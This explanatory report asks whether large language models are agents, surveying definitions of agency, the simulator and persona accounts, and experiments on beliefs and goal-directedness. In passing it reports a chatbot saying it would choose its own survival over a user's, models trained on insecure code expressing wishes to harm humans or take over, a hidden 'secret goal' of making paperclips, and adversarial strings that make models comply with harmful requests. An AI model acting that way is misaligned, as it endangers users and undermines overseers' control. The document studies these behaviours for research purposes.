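# Are large language models agents, and what does the answer change in forecasts of AI?

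## What is being asked when people ask whether a language model is an agent?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies also run these models inside software that can open files, browse the web and execute commands, and they sell the combination as an "AI agent". In philosophy, "agent" usually means a system that has goals and picks actions to reach them, which is a more demanding standard. Researchers disagree about whether language models meet it. The disagreement matters to AI forecasters because many of their expectations come from thinking about people or ideal goal-seeking machines, and a language model might resemble neither.

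A plain version of the dispute appeared on LessWrong, an internet forum with a long-standing interest in the dangers of AI. Zvi (2025), in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, argued that the field was still moving fast toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do any intellectual work a person can. In a comment on the post, Thane Ruthenis agreed that progress was fast but denied that it was leading to AGI. Ruthenis had tried two leading models of that year, o3 on mathematical research and Opus 4.1 on programming, and found them weaker than expected "precisely along the dimension of agency". Ruthenis still gave about a 20% chance that language models would scale to something transformative or lethal.

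Another commenter, niplav, asked why anyone should define AGI by what goes on inside a system rather than by what it can do. The reply, apparently Ruthenis's judging from the thread, compared language models to Taylor polynomials, simple formulas that approximate complicated functions near a chosen point. For instance, x − x³/6 approximates the sine of x. At x = 1 it gives 0.833, close to the true value of 0.841, but at x = 10 it gives about −157, while the true value is −0.54. On this view, humans run the real algorithm for general intelligence, and a language model runs an approximation that is good in some domains and may be useless in others.

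The reply argued that "porting intuitions about agents" leads people to predict that the length of task AI can handle will grow faster than exponentially, that AI development will take a "sharp left turn", and that some given amount of computing power and data must be enough for superintelligence. These predictions become suspect if the underlying system is not really an agent. In this report, an agent intuition is an expectation about an AI system that is carried over from how people or ideal goal-seekers behave. Ruthenis did not say that the predictions are false. If language models are acquiring the same general skills that people have, the reply said, faster-than-exponential growth in task length is quite likely. If they are a domain-limited approximation, the present trend may just continue for as long as the inputs keep growing. niplav doubted that there is one correct algorithm to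 approximate, and suspected that there are a great many, which differ along many dimensions. If that is right, there is no single answer to whether a language model is a real agent or an approximation, and a forecaster has to ask about each property separately.

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%, where length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The superexponential forecast is that each doubling of the time horizon will take less time than the one before.

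Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described a scenario he named the "sharp left turn", in which an AI's capabilities generalize far beyond its training but its alignment does not. Alignment is the match between what the system does or aims at and what its developers intend.

### From predicted text to actions

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Ordinary code then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and runs the model again, so the text is produced one token at a time. The model consists of billions of numbers called weights. During initial training, developers adjust the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next in a very large body of existing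 text. A model that has had only this training is called a base model. Given the first half of a quarrel, a base model continues the quarrel. Given a question, it may well produce more questions instead of an answer, since lists of questions are common in text.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on sample conversations in which an assistant gives helpful answers, and then apply reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model generates many outputs, a scoring procedure assigns each one a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Reinforcement learning matters for the question of agency because it can reward an outcome, even one that comes at the end of a long series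 of steps, whereas initial training rewards resemblance to existing text, whatever the text was for. Rewarding outcomes is at least the kind of pressure that might produce something like a goal, though the post-trained model is still a program that assigns probabilities to the next token.

A scaffold is the software that connects that program to the world by giving the model tools and memory and calling it repeatedly. Suppose a shop's report page crashes whenever a customer has no orders. The scaffold sends the model a text containing the programmer's complaint and a list of commands for reading a file, editing a file and running the tests. The model's output ends with the command "run the tests". The scaffold detects the command, runs the tests and appends the result to the text. The result shows a division by zero in a function that computes averages. On the next call, the model outputs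 a command to open the file containing that function, and on the call after that, an edit that makes the function return 0 for an empty list. When the tests run again, the crash is gone, but a different test fails because another part of the shop's code requires "no value" instead of 0. The next output contains a sentence about the conflict and a second edit. This time all the tests pass, the model outputs a closing message with no command, and the scaffold stops.

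The weights did not change during this episode, and only the growing text carried over from one call to the next. No component of the system is labeled "goal". Yet a programmer watching the screen would say that the system was trying to fix the crash, saw its first attempt fail, and tried something else. The industry calls a language model running in a scaffold on a task a "language-model agent", but we can't tell from the name whether it is an agent.

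### Four meanings of "agent"

People disagreed about what "agent" meant in AI long before language models. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) traces the term's use in AI to a 1973 paper and finds disagreement from early on. In 1995, the standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, described an agent as something that operates autonomously, perceives its environment, persists over time, adapts to change and pursues goals. Other textbooks required only sensory input and actions that affect the surroundings, a definition that a thermostat meets. Also in 1995, Wooldridge and Jennings warned that "agent" might become a "noise term". Definitions still differ for language models. Anthropic reserves the word for systems in which the model directs its own process and use of tools, while LangChain, which makes scaffold software, applies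 it to any system that uses a language model to decide an application's control flow. Bent would require lasting, measurable effects on an environment, pursuit of a goal through multi-step planning, and a record of the environment's state that persists between interactions. A basic chatbot does not meet these requirements, but the bug-fixer does, although its record is only a growing text file.

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett approached the question by considering how an observer predicts what an object will do. The observer can use the object's physics, what its designer built it to do, or a third method, which Dennett called the intentional stance. An observer taking this stance assumes that the object is rational, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.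 Dennett's example was a chess computer. Its opponent assumes that it is trying to win, looks for its best move and expects it to play that move. Nobody playing against the computer predicts its moves from the voltages in its circuits, and few could predict them from its code.

The stance also fits a thermostat, which "wants" the room at 20° and "believes" it is colder, but anyone who knows how the switch works gains nothing by describing it that way. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) repeats the observation that ascribing beliefs is easiest with transparent machines and most useful with opaque ones. Language models are among the most opaque machines. The paper discusses a case in which a model's text used the invented name "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre, and argues that supposing the model intended the two names to be equivalent explains the output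 more easily than any account of the model's implementation.

Under the causal definition in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022), a system is an agent if it would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, in response to a change in what those actions do. The paper's example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but because of ice it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Going right therefore yields cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If the cheese were instead on the right with probability 0.1, these two probabilities would swap. A mouse that goes for cheese counts as an agent because it would switch to going left once it learned of the change.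 A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not count, because it would not change if someone widened the pipe.

Under this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because if an engineer rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on in the cold. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, since they would have built it differently had they known. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the reinforcement learning training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because that policy stays fixed after training. A deployed language model also has fixed weights. But Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because humans adapt when suitably informed, and note that ordinary language is an easy way to inform them. A language model can be informed in the same way. If the bug-fixer is told that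 the edit command now adds text to a file instead of replacing it, or discovers this from a garbled file, its later commands will probably change, even though its weights do not. Whether this is a new policy or one fixed policy responding to a new input depends on where one draws the line between the system and what it reads.

Agency may also come in degrees. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring it along three dimensions, separately from intelligence. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences and ways of deciding from task to task. Independent operation is how far it can proceed without a human, by making reasonable assumptions instead of asking. Goal persistence is whether it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles and changes its method when the first one fails. They suggest measuring each dimension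 from a model's internal activations with simple statistical probes, then turning it up or down with a "slider". They say the proposal needs empirical validation.

The four definitions sort three familiar systems as follows.

| | Thermostat | Chess program | Language-model agent fixing a bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook: perceives, and acts toward goals | Yes on the loose version: a temperature in, a switch out | Yes, with the board as its environment | Yes: test results in, commands out |
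| Intentional stance: predictable as a rational pursuer of goals | Yes, to no advantage | Yes, and an opponent has no better method | Often; how often is a matter for experiment |
| Causal: would act differently if its actions had different effects | No, unless one includes its designers | Only if new rules, typed in by a programmer, count as informing it | Disputable: fixed weights, but responsive to what it reads |
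| Degree: rigidity, independence, persistence | Perfectly rigid and independent; never changes its method | Rigid and persistent, within one game | Varies with the prompt, the scaffold and the training |

The thermostat's marks in the last row suggest that even a simple device can have rigidity and independence, and that most of what people mean by agency is persistence, which requires a change of method. For the language-model agent, only the textbook definition gives a clear answer. The other three require more facts or a decision about what to count.

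Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that such decisions are unavoidable. They start from a common account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal, and they argue that each part needs a prior choice by the observer. Goals are the clearest case. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° fits the description "has the goal of setting the room to 20°", and a rock on a slope fits "has the goal of rolling down". The mathematics of inferring goals from behaviour has the same problem, because a reward function that gives zero to everything makes every action equally good and is therefore consistent with any behaviour. Some outside criterion has to rule out trivial goals, and one candidate they mention is Dennett's criterion of usefulness. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing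 Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. The objection is fair if one wants an objective feature, but a forecaster may not need one, provided that everyone in the argument keeps to the same frame.

### Being an agent, and being predictable as one

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing whether a language model is an agent with whether treating it as one predicts what it will do. Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that language models lack the agency that matters for moral responsibility. That agency requires intentions that belong to the system itself and actions that it owns as commitments, and Keshet argues that drawing tokens at random from a learned distribution supplies neither. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework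 for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) reports a related criticism, that these systems have no goal-directedness independent of their prompts. Both points could be correct whether or not the intentional stance predicts the next command in the bug-fixing loop.

That second question can be tested experimentally, and Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested part of it in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. They asked the models 16 questions about each case. Some asked how likely a given answer was. Others asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient, and described the same stakes in different ways: act if the probability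 exceeds 33%, treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or accept a bet at two to one.

If a model acts as though it holds a belief about the case, a single hidden number z between 0 and 1, its degree of belief, should account for all 16 answers. For the yes-or-no decisions the fitted relation was

logit Pr(act) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0,

where the logit of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). In words, the higher the belief, the likelier the action. The simplicity is deliberate, because a sufficiently flexible formula could encode any behaviour in one number and would show nothing. The experimenters then estimated z from a model's probability answers and used it to predict the decisions, and also did the reverse.

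With the most capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly between 80% and 95% of the time, where chance would give 50%, and explained roughly 60 to 90% of the variance. They stayed accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on two of the areas and applied it to the third. The predictions were much less accurate for small models, which often needed a higher degree of belief before acting when the prompt described the choice as a bet. This inconsistency was largely absent from the strongest model. Whether this stance predicts a language model's behavior therefore appears to depend on the model, and the stance appears to have become more predictive over time. The experiment has two limits for forecasting. It tested single decisions, not hundreds of steps in a row. Its prompts also supplied the stakes, so it supports describing models as having beliefs but gives little evidence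 about whether a model has goals that its user did not give it.

Ascribing beliefs to language models also raises a difficulty that seldom arises with people and animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) uses the same pragmatic standard, on which a system has a belief to the extent that ascribing it predicts behaviour. It points out that a language model's apparent beliefs change easily with context, and that a model readily treats a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A colleague's reaction to being told that the building is on fire shows what the colleague believes, but a model given the same sentence may write a scene from a story about a fire.

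People have long argued over whether the two questions can have different answers. In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasted a realist, who thinks having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact that observers can make good guesses about, with an interpretationist, who thinks it is more like having style or talent. For a strict interpretationist, anything predictable as an agent is an agent, so there is only one question. A thought experiment in Ruthenis's comment counts against this view. It describes an infinite table that lists the action a general intelligence would take for every possible sequence of observations. On a computer able to hold it, the table would behave exactly like that intelligence, and the intentional stance would never fail. A finite table, even an unfathomably large one, would only approximate the intelligence, and the approximation would get worse as the table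 shrank.

Even a forecaster who cares only about predicting a model's behaviour has reason to look at what produces it. The forecaster has evidence from tasks that people have already given to models, and wants to know about longer tasks and stronger models. For this purpose, an agent is a system whose behaviour is well predicted by supposing that it has goals and picks actions to reach them. But those predictions may hold only over a certain range of tasks and models, and what produces the behaviour is some of the best evidence about where that range ends. The same caution applies to inferences in either direction between today's models and powerful agents. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* argues that the classic arguments for danger were always about powerful artificial agents, not AI in general. If today's models are not agents of that kind, the arguments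 do not straightforwardly apply to them, and their good behaviour is correspondingly weak evidence against the arguments.

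## Which part of a language-model system could be the agent?

A programmer who watches a language-model agent fix a bug may say that it wants the tests to pass, without asking what "it" is. "It" could be the trained weights, which may be serving thousands of other customers at the same time. It could be the character that the model portrays in the text, here a helpful assistant who is good at programming. Or it could be the whole system of weights, scaffold and memory, which is the only one of the three that can open a file.

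Which part of the system counts as the agent affects what a forecaster should extrapolate. If a goal belonged to the weights, it would be active in every conversation, even when it was not visible. If it belonged to the character, it would last as long as the text kept evoking that character. If it belonged to the whole system, an engineer could change it by editing a memory file, without further training.

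### The weights as a simulator

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argued that the weights have no goals, and that a chatbot's apparent goals are those of a character it is playing. They started from the simplest way to turn a base model into a chatbot, in which the developer places a hidden text before the conversation. This text introduces a dialogue, describes one of the speakers as, say, a polite and knowledgeable assistant, and gives a few sample exchanges. After the user's question, the base model continues the text as it always does, and the most plausible continuation is what such an assistant would reply.

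Unlike an actor, who usually knows who the character is before the play starts, a base model has settled nothing in advance. Shanahan and colleagues illustrated this with the game of 20 questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, asks some yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all of its answers, but if the user regenerates that reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. If its answers had established that the object was alive, smaller than a cat and found in ponds, it might name a newt the first time and a goldfish the second. A person who had thought of a newt would say newt both times. The chatbot never had an object in mind, and each answer only narrowed the range of objects it could name later.

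On this account, the speaker's personality works the same way. Many speakers could have produced the text so far, and each new sentence rules some of them out. A user can steer the conversation, deliberately or by accident, until the most likely speaker is one the developer never intended. Shanahan and colleagues use the term "simulator" for the weights together with the code that picks tokens and the user interface. They take the term from Janus, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, and say the simulator has no agency of its own, "not even in a degraded sense".

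They also noted that the guessing game is easy to fix. The system could write "newt" in a hidden note before the first question and then answer consistently with it. But the commitment would be stored in the note, and the weights would be unchanged.

The way developers train a base model also counts against attributing goals to it. During initial training the model never acts, because its output has no effect on which passage it receives next, and it is never rewarded for bringing anything about. This is a reason to doubt even that a base model "wants" to predict text well. A system with that desire would probably steer conversations toward predictable topics, and initial training doesn't reward the model for doing so.

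The account yields predictions about false statements. If a chatbot is making something up, regenerating the reply should produce many different answers. If it is playing an honest speaker with outdated information, it should give the same wrong answer each time. For example, a model whose training text ends before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup would keep naming France as champions. A chatbot playing a liar would also give any one listener consistent answers, but it would have to tell different lies to listeners who know different things. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that plays a dishonest car dealer and has to deceive one buyer about a car's age and another about its mileage. Someone who played both buyers in separate conversations would detect the deception.

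In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly told a user that if it had to choose between his survival and its own, it would probably choose its own. On the simulator account, it said this because its training text includes many speakers who fear death. It is unclear what the chatbot would be saving. It could be certain servers, the process that serves all current users, the single conversation, or a stored copy that someone could restart later. People rarely face this question, because for them survival means the survival of one body. So a forecaster who expects a language model to preserve itself because people do is relying on an intuition about agents that doesn't indicate what the system would protect. Shanahan and colleagues did not find this reassuring, because once a chatbot can send email or reach a bank account, money it sends while playing a character is still lost.

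Their argument is restricted to base models. They said it was unclear how reinforcement learning would affect the argument, and that with such training the distinction between the simulator and its characters might start to break down. Nearly all the systems that forecasters care about have had a great deal of reinforcement learning.

### The assistant character as the agent

When developers first asked base models to continue the speech of a helpful AI assistant, hardly any text by such assistants existed for the models to learn from. The developers had specified how the character should behave, but nostalgebraist (2025) argued in *the void* that they had left the model to work out who would behave that way. On this view, the assistant is an underspecified character, and the model fills the gaps with whatever it has learned about people and fictional machines.

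*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies the idea to post-training. A base model learns to portray many characters because predicting what people write requires some grasp of what they believe and want. Post-training then selects one of these characters, the Assistant, and refines its traits. Each training example pairs a prompt with a reply. Marks and colleagues suggest asking what sort of character would give that reply to that prompt, and predict that training on the example will make the Assistant more like that character.

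In its strictest form this is Bayes' rule:

P(character | reply) ∝ P(reply | character) × P(character)

A character becomes more probable the more likely it would have been to give the reply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model starts with a 90% probability that the Assistant is a competent and honest programmer, 9% that it is careless and 1% that it is malicious. Training then rewards a reply that contains a security hole nobody asked for. If the honest programmer would write such a reply 1% of the time, the careless one 20% and the malicious one 80%, multiplying these by the starting probabilities gives 0.009, 0.018 and 0.008. Dividing each by their sum gives 26%, 51% and 23%, so a single example has raised the probability of the malicious character from 1% to 23%. If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class, all three characters would have been about equally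 likely to supply it, and the percentages would hardly have changed.

Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests, and the models then expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. When experimenters changed the training prompts so that the user asked for insecure code, this broader effect disappeared, although the code was essentially the same. In another case, a model trained to use archaic names for birds stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did for part of the 19th century. These results are the best evidence for the character account, because the obvious alternative, that a model trained on a narrow habit acquires only that habit, predicts different results.

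Models' internal activity also provides evidence. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity that was stronger in versions with this broad misbehaviour, and they could increase or reduce the misbehaviour by amplifying or suppressing the pattern. The same pattern appears when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Anthropic has found similar patterns that control other character traits, and calls them persona vectors. Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how assistant-like the current speaker is. The base models have it too, and there it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. This suggests that post-training selected a kind of character the base models could already represent. However, Marks and colleagues warn that existing tools may be better at finding patterns left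 over from initial training than patterns that post-training created, which would bias the evidence towards that conclusion.

They also cite examples of assistants sounding human. Claude, Anthropic's model, writes of "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar, and a Claude model that ran a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. This is weaker evidence, since a model trained on human text would probably sound human on almost any account. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Claude Opus 4's hidden reasoning was started with words about not revealing a secret goal. The model continued that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. No obvious form of post-training would reward an interest in paperclips, so the model seems to have supplied the kind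 of secret that an AI in a story would have.

Some errors don't look like mistakes any character would make. Assistants have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and one Claude model said that 3 + 5 = 8 was incorrect, then immediately corrected itself and apologized. Marks and colleagues reply that a novelist who wrongly thinks water boils at 50°C will write characters who think so too, so the fault lies in the author's knowledge, not the character. The reply is plausible for arithmetic, but it makes the account harder to refute, since one could explain away any strange behaviour as a failure to portray the character well.

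One might object that an entity that can become someone else when the conversation changes is too insubstantial to be an agent. Kind (2025), in *Humans Are Voids Too*, answers that people also speak as different characters, for example in improvised theatre or when they change how they talk to suit their company. This shows that an agent can play several characters. But an actor has the same bodily needs and financial obligations whichever character they play, and a language model may have nothing comparable that persists across its characters.

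### Is there anyone behind the character?

Marks and colleagues are mainly unsure whether all of an assistant's agency comes from its character or whether some comes from something underneath. By agency they mean, roughly, the pursuit of preferred outcomes. At one extreme is what they call the operating system view, which extends the simulator account to post-trained models. On this view, the weights run the character roughly as the laws of physics run a person, with no aims for it. At the other extreme is the "masked shoggoth", named after a tentacled creature that internet cartoons show wearing a friendly mask. On that view, the weights have acquired alien aims of their own. They portray the assistant only because doing so serves those aims and, unlike the simulator, could stop portraying it.

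In between they describe a router, a simple mechanism that chooses which character to portray. If developers rewarded a chatbot for keeping users engaged, training might produce weights that switch to whichever character holds a particular user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even if no single character wanted to. Such a mechanism would probably be crude, and its "goal" would be easy to guess from what the developers had rewarded.

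A plot could also shape some of the system's behavior. A model that has learned from novels might continue a conversation as a story in which a helpful assistant is slowly corrupted, without the assistant planning its own corruption. This would make forecasting harder, because studying the assistant's present goals would not reveal where the story was heading.

Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect the character to account for most of an assistant's agency. The first is that post-training may mostly bring out abilities that a base model already has. The evidence on this is mixed. Guo and colleagues found that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in their initial training text, but Donoway and colleagues found that small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire new abilities. The second reason is that a model can already portray people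 who pursue goals, and using that ability to satisfy a training process that rewards helpful conversation is easier than developing a separate kind of goal pursuit from nothing. Marks and colleagues compare this reuse to evolution, which reshaped the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers.

The economy argument depends on what developers train for. Programs that started from random weights have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, without human games to imitate, so any pursuit of victory they have did not come from characters in text. Marks and colleagues accept that scaling up post-training gives this kind of agency more opportunity to develop.

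### The whole system as the agent

Engineers mostly assume that the third candidate is the agent. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as things that perform actions, observe the effects and use this feedback to adapt their policy. It defines an agentic language model as a model plus a harness, another word for the scaffold. By this definition the weights alone are at most a component of an agent, because without the harness they neither act nor observe effects.

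The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini go further and ascribe beliefs and desires to language-model agents. One can argue for this from what beliefs and desires do. A belief changes with the evidence and affects many later choices, and a desire persists and steers those choices toward some result. Suppose the bug-fixing system writes in a notes file that the report page crashes for customers with no orders, that another part of the shop's code needs "no value" instead of 0, and that the programmer wants both to work. The next day it reads the notes, avoids yesterday's mistake and continues the repair. The first two notes do much of what a belief does, and the last does some of what a desire does. The notes are not in the weights, and a character without them would have to start again.

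Patrick Butlin ties agency to reinforcement learning, in which the results of a system's earlier actions change how it acts later. Most language models, however, stop learning this way before they are deployed. Butlin's argument therefore supports calling the training process an agent, as Kenton and colleagues do, more directly than calling the deployed system one. It would support both equally if deployed systems kept learning from the results of their actions, and van Duijn and colleagues describe harnesses that use reinforcement learning to adapt an agent's policy.

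Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that language-model agents are not agents in the normal sense, with or without scaffolding. They say that before anyone can ask whether a thing plans or reasons, there must be a thing that does so, and it must meet four conditions. It must be identifiable, so that an observer can tell it apart from its surroundings and from other agents. It must have continuity, remaining the same agent from moment to moment within a session. It must have persistence, remaining the same agent across sessions and despite small disturbances. And it must be consistent, with descriptions, aims and actions that do not contradict one another.

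They attribute the trouble to the underlying models. The weights keep no record of earlier exchanges, so each call starts afresh. Tokens are sampled randomly, so the same prompt can produce different results, and small changes in wording can grow into large changes in output. The system learns about the world only through tokens, which can be ambiguous or tampered with.

A scaffold with memory solves some of these problems. It provides most of the continuity, because each call receives the text of earlier calls. It also provides some persistence, because notes can survive between sessions, though a poor summary can omit or reverse a decision. It helps less with consistency. Perrier and Bennett point out that stored memory is just more text in the prompt, and that a model can read a record of its decision and still contradict it. Memory may even make identifiability worse, because it is hard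 to say whether two systems that run on the same weights and share half their notes are two agents or one. Tools help a little here because their logs show which system made each call, but systems can share tools too.

Perrier and Bennett offer an argument but no measurements of their own, and they accept that how far these problems interfere with agency is largely an empirical question. Their comparison with companies also weakens their case. They say that a company, which has no body or brain, persists because stable legal practices treat it as one thing. Engineers could do something similar for a language-model agent by giving it a fixed account, a protected memory and a log that nobody else can write to. These measures could not make the agent consistent, and consistency is the condition a forecaster should care about most. A programmer, for example, has little reason to care whether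 Tuesday's system is strictly the same agent as Monday's, provided that it is still trying to fix the same bug.

### What each position predicts

The positions imply different predictions about three changes that a forecaster is likely to see. None of their proponents has stated these predictions in this form, but they follow fairly directly from each position's account of what the agent is.

| | A user rewords the prompt | Developers scale up reinforcement learning | Engineers make memory permanent |
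|---|---|---|---|
| Weights as simulator | Goals change whenever the wording suggests a different speaker | Goals still depend on the prompt, within a narrower range | No new source of goals, only a longer prompt |
| Weights with aims of their own | Surface behaviour changes and the aim does not | The aim grows stronger and appears under every character | The same aim, with better means of pursuing it |
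| Assistant character | Goals hold until the wording evokes someone else, and then many traits change together | Traits sharpen but remain recognisably human | Old conversations become evidence about who is speaking, and can steady the character or bend it |
| Whole system | Little effect while the record of the goal is intact | More agency, since behaviour depends more on results | Goals last between sessions, and copies with different memories grow apart |

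The hardest rewording case for the character account comes from Zou and colleagues, who used an automatic search to find near-gibberish strings of punctuation and half-words that make models comply with harmful requests. No plausible person would become more willing to help with a crime after reading one. Marks and colleagues answer that the search looked for strings that make the reply open with something like "Sure, here's", and that a speaker who has begun to comply will most likely continue. If that is right, the string acts on the weights, and the character's compliance is a result. The whole-system account has trouble here as well, because a written record of the goal doesn't help if the model misreads it.

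The evidence on reinforcement learning is mostly impressions. Developers greatly increased post-training during 2025, but Marks and colleagues did not have the impression that the character account had become a worse guide to assistants' behaviour. By contrast, nostalgebraist reports in *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)* that assistants' personalities seem to be growing less coherent even as the models grow more capable. If he is right, that counts against the prediction that more training sharpens the character, though it does not show that aims have formed anywhere else. Marks and colleagues expect the character account to be least reliable when developers train models for work that no human speaker does, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor readings. But newer models also learn from text about earlier chatbots, which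 gives them an increasingly detailed assistant to imitate.

Researchers have studied permanent memory less. Lu and colleagues found that some conversations, especially emotional ones, shift a model's internal activity away from its assistant-like region, and that the model behaves less like an assistant as this happens. If a single conversation can do this, a memory that carries forward months of conversations might change the character considerably, even if nobody intends it and the weights stay the same.

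### Telling the positions apart

Marks and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to separating the weights from the character. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message, in the user's voice, in which a coin flip would decide between two tasks. Heads meant working out the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result, so the model had to continue the user's words rather than the assistant's. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. They repeated this with 50 combinations of tasks that the model likes and dislikes, using each pair both ways round to rule out a bias toward the word "heads". The post-trained model consistently favoured the outcome that led to its preferred task, while the base model it came from gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

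The assistant's preferences had affected text that the assistant was not supposed to be writing, as one would expect if post-training had put preferences into the weights themselves. But a model that has seen many conversations with harmless requests may simply have learned that requests are usually harmless. Other behaviour is evidence against preferences in the weights. When Claude Opus 4.6 received "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat markers, it treated the words as part of a programmer's notebook file and completed the file's technical details, much as a base model would. An agent with firm aims of its own would presumably have pursued them instead. Marks and colleagues do not think these observations settle much.

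A variation on the coin flip could test whether a preference belongs to the character or to the weights. An experimenter would choose two harmless tasks, such as arithmetic and proofreading, and a model whose default assistant prefers arithmetic. The prompt would introduce a different assistant who prefers proofreading, and the model would again have to continue the user's message. The preference would belong to the character if the bias switched to proofreading, and to the weights if it stayed with arithmetic. The experimenter could also measure how much description it takes to switch the bias. The simulator account predicts that a sentence or two should be enough, while the persona selection model predicts that the trained assistant will be hard to displace.

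To test the whole-system view, an experimenter could swap parts of the system during a long task. Halfway through a week's work, the experimenter would replace the weights with another company's model of similar ability and leave the notes, tools and logs in place. In a second run, the experimenter would keep the weights and replace the notes with those of a system that had been working toward a different goal. If both models pursued the goal their notes were written for, then the goal was in the notes. If the original model instead detected that the new notes did not fit and returned to its earlier work, then something in the weights or the character had maintained the goal.

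## Do language models pursue goals consistently?

Looking for the part of a system that holds a goal makes sense only if the system pursues some goal steadily enough for an observer to notice. A language-model agent that fixes a crash may be pursuing the fix, or it may just be producing the commands that usually follow a crash report. An observer can't tell which from one easy task, but the difference should show when the work becomes tedious or when something irrelevant but tempting turns up.

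### Separating effort from ability

A failed task is weak evidence about a system's goals, because the system may have lacked the ability to do it. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) therefore first measured the relevant abilities separately. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its abilities to reach the goal it has been given.

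Their models worked with simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but the readings had random errors of around 10%, and the prompt explained that repeated measurements would give a better estimate. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of a single block. The experimenters took the errors it made there, added them to the true heights of the blocks in the tower task, and simulated a builder that stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. The simulated tower is what the model would have built if it had measured as carefully in the larger task as it did in the smaller one. The score is then

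goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result).

Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. In an invented example, a precise measurer and a clumsy one both build towers averaging 16 cm. The simulation predicts 17 cm for the precise measurer, so its score is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5. The simulation predicts only 16 cm for the clumsy one, which measures badly even when measuring is its only task, so its score is 1. The precise measurer scores lower for equally tall towers because it didn't make full use of its ability.

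Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using three to five blocks and 30 runs for each setting. In some tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one version, the software replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

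Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short on tasks that required measurement, though the margin was too small to be certain. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure several times, and then built a poor pair of towers from the single readings. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was its only task, but did no better than the other models when it also had to work out the arrangement. The experimenters found that longer transcripts alone could not explain the decline in measuring.

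Gemini's behaviour, which we would call laziness in a person, may come from its training. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their outputs short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. A low score may therefore mean that the model follows the user's goal weakly, or that it also follows a habit that training rewarded. The score covers only the goal in the prompt, so we can't use it to tell whether a model has any others.

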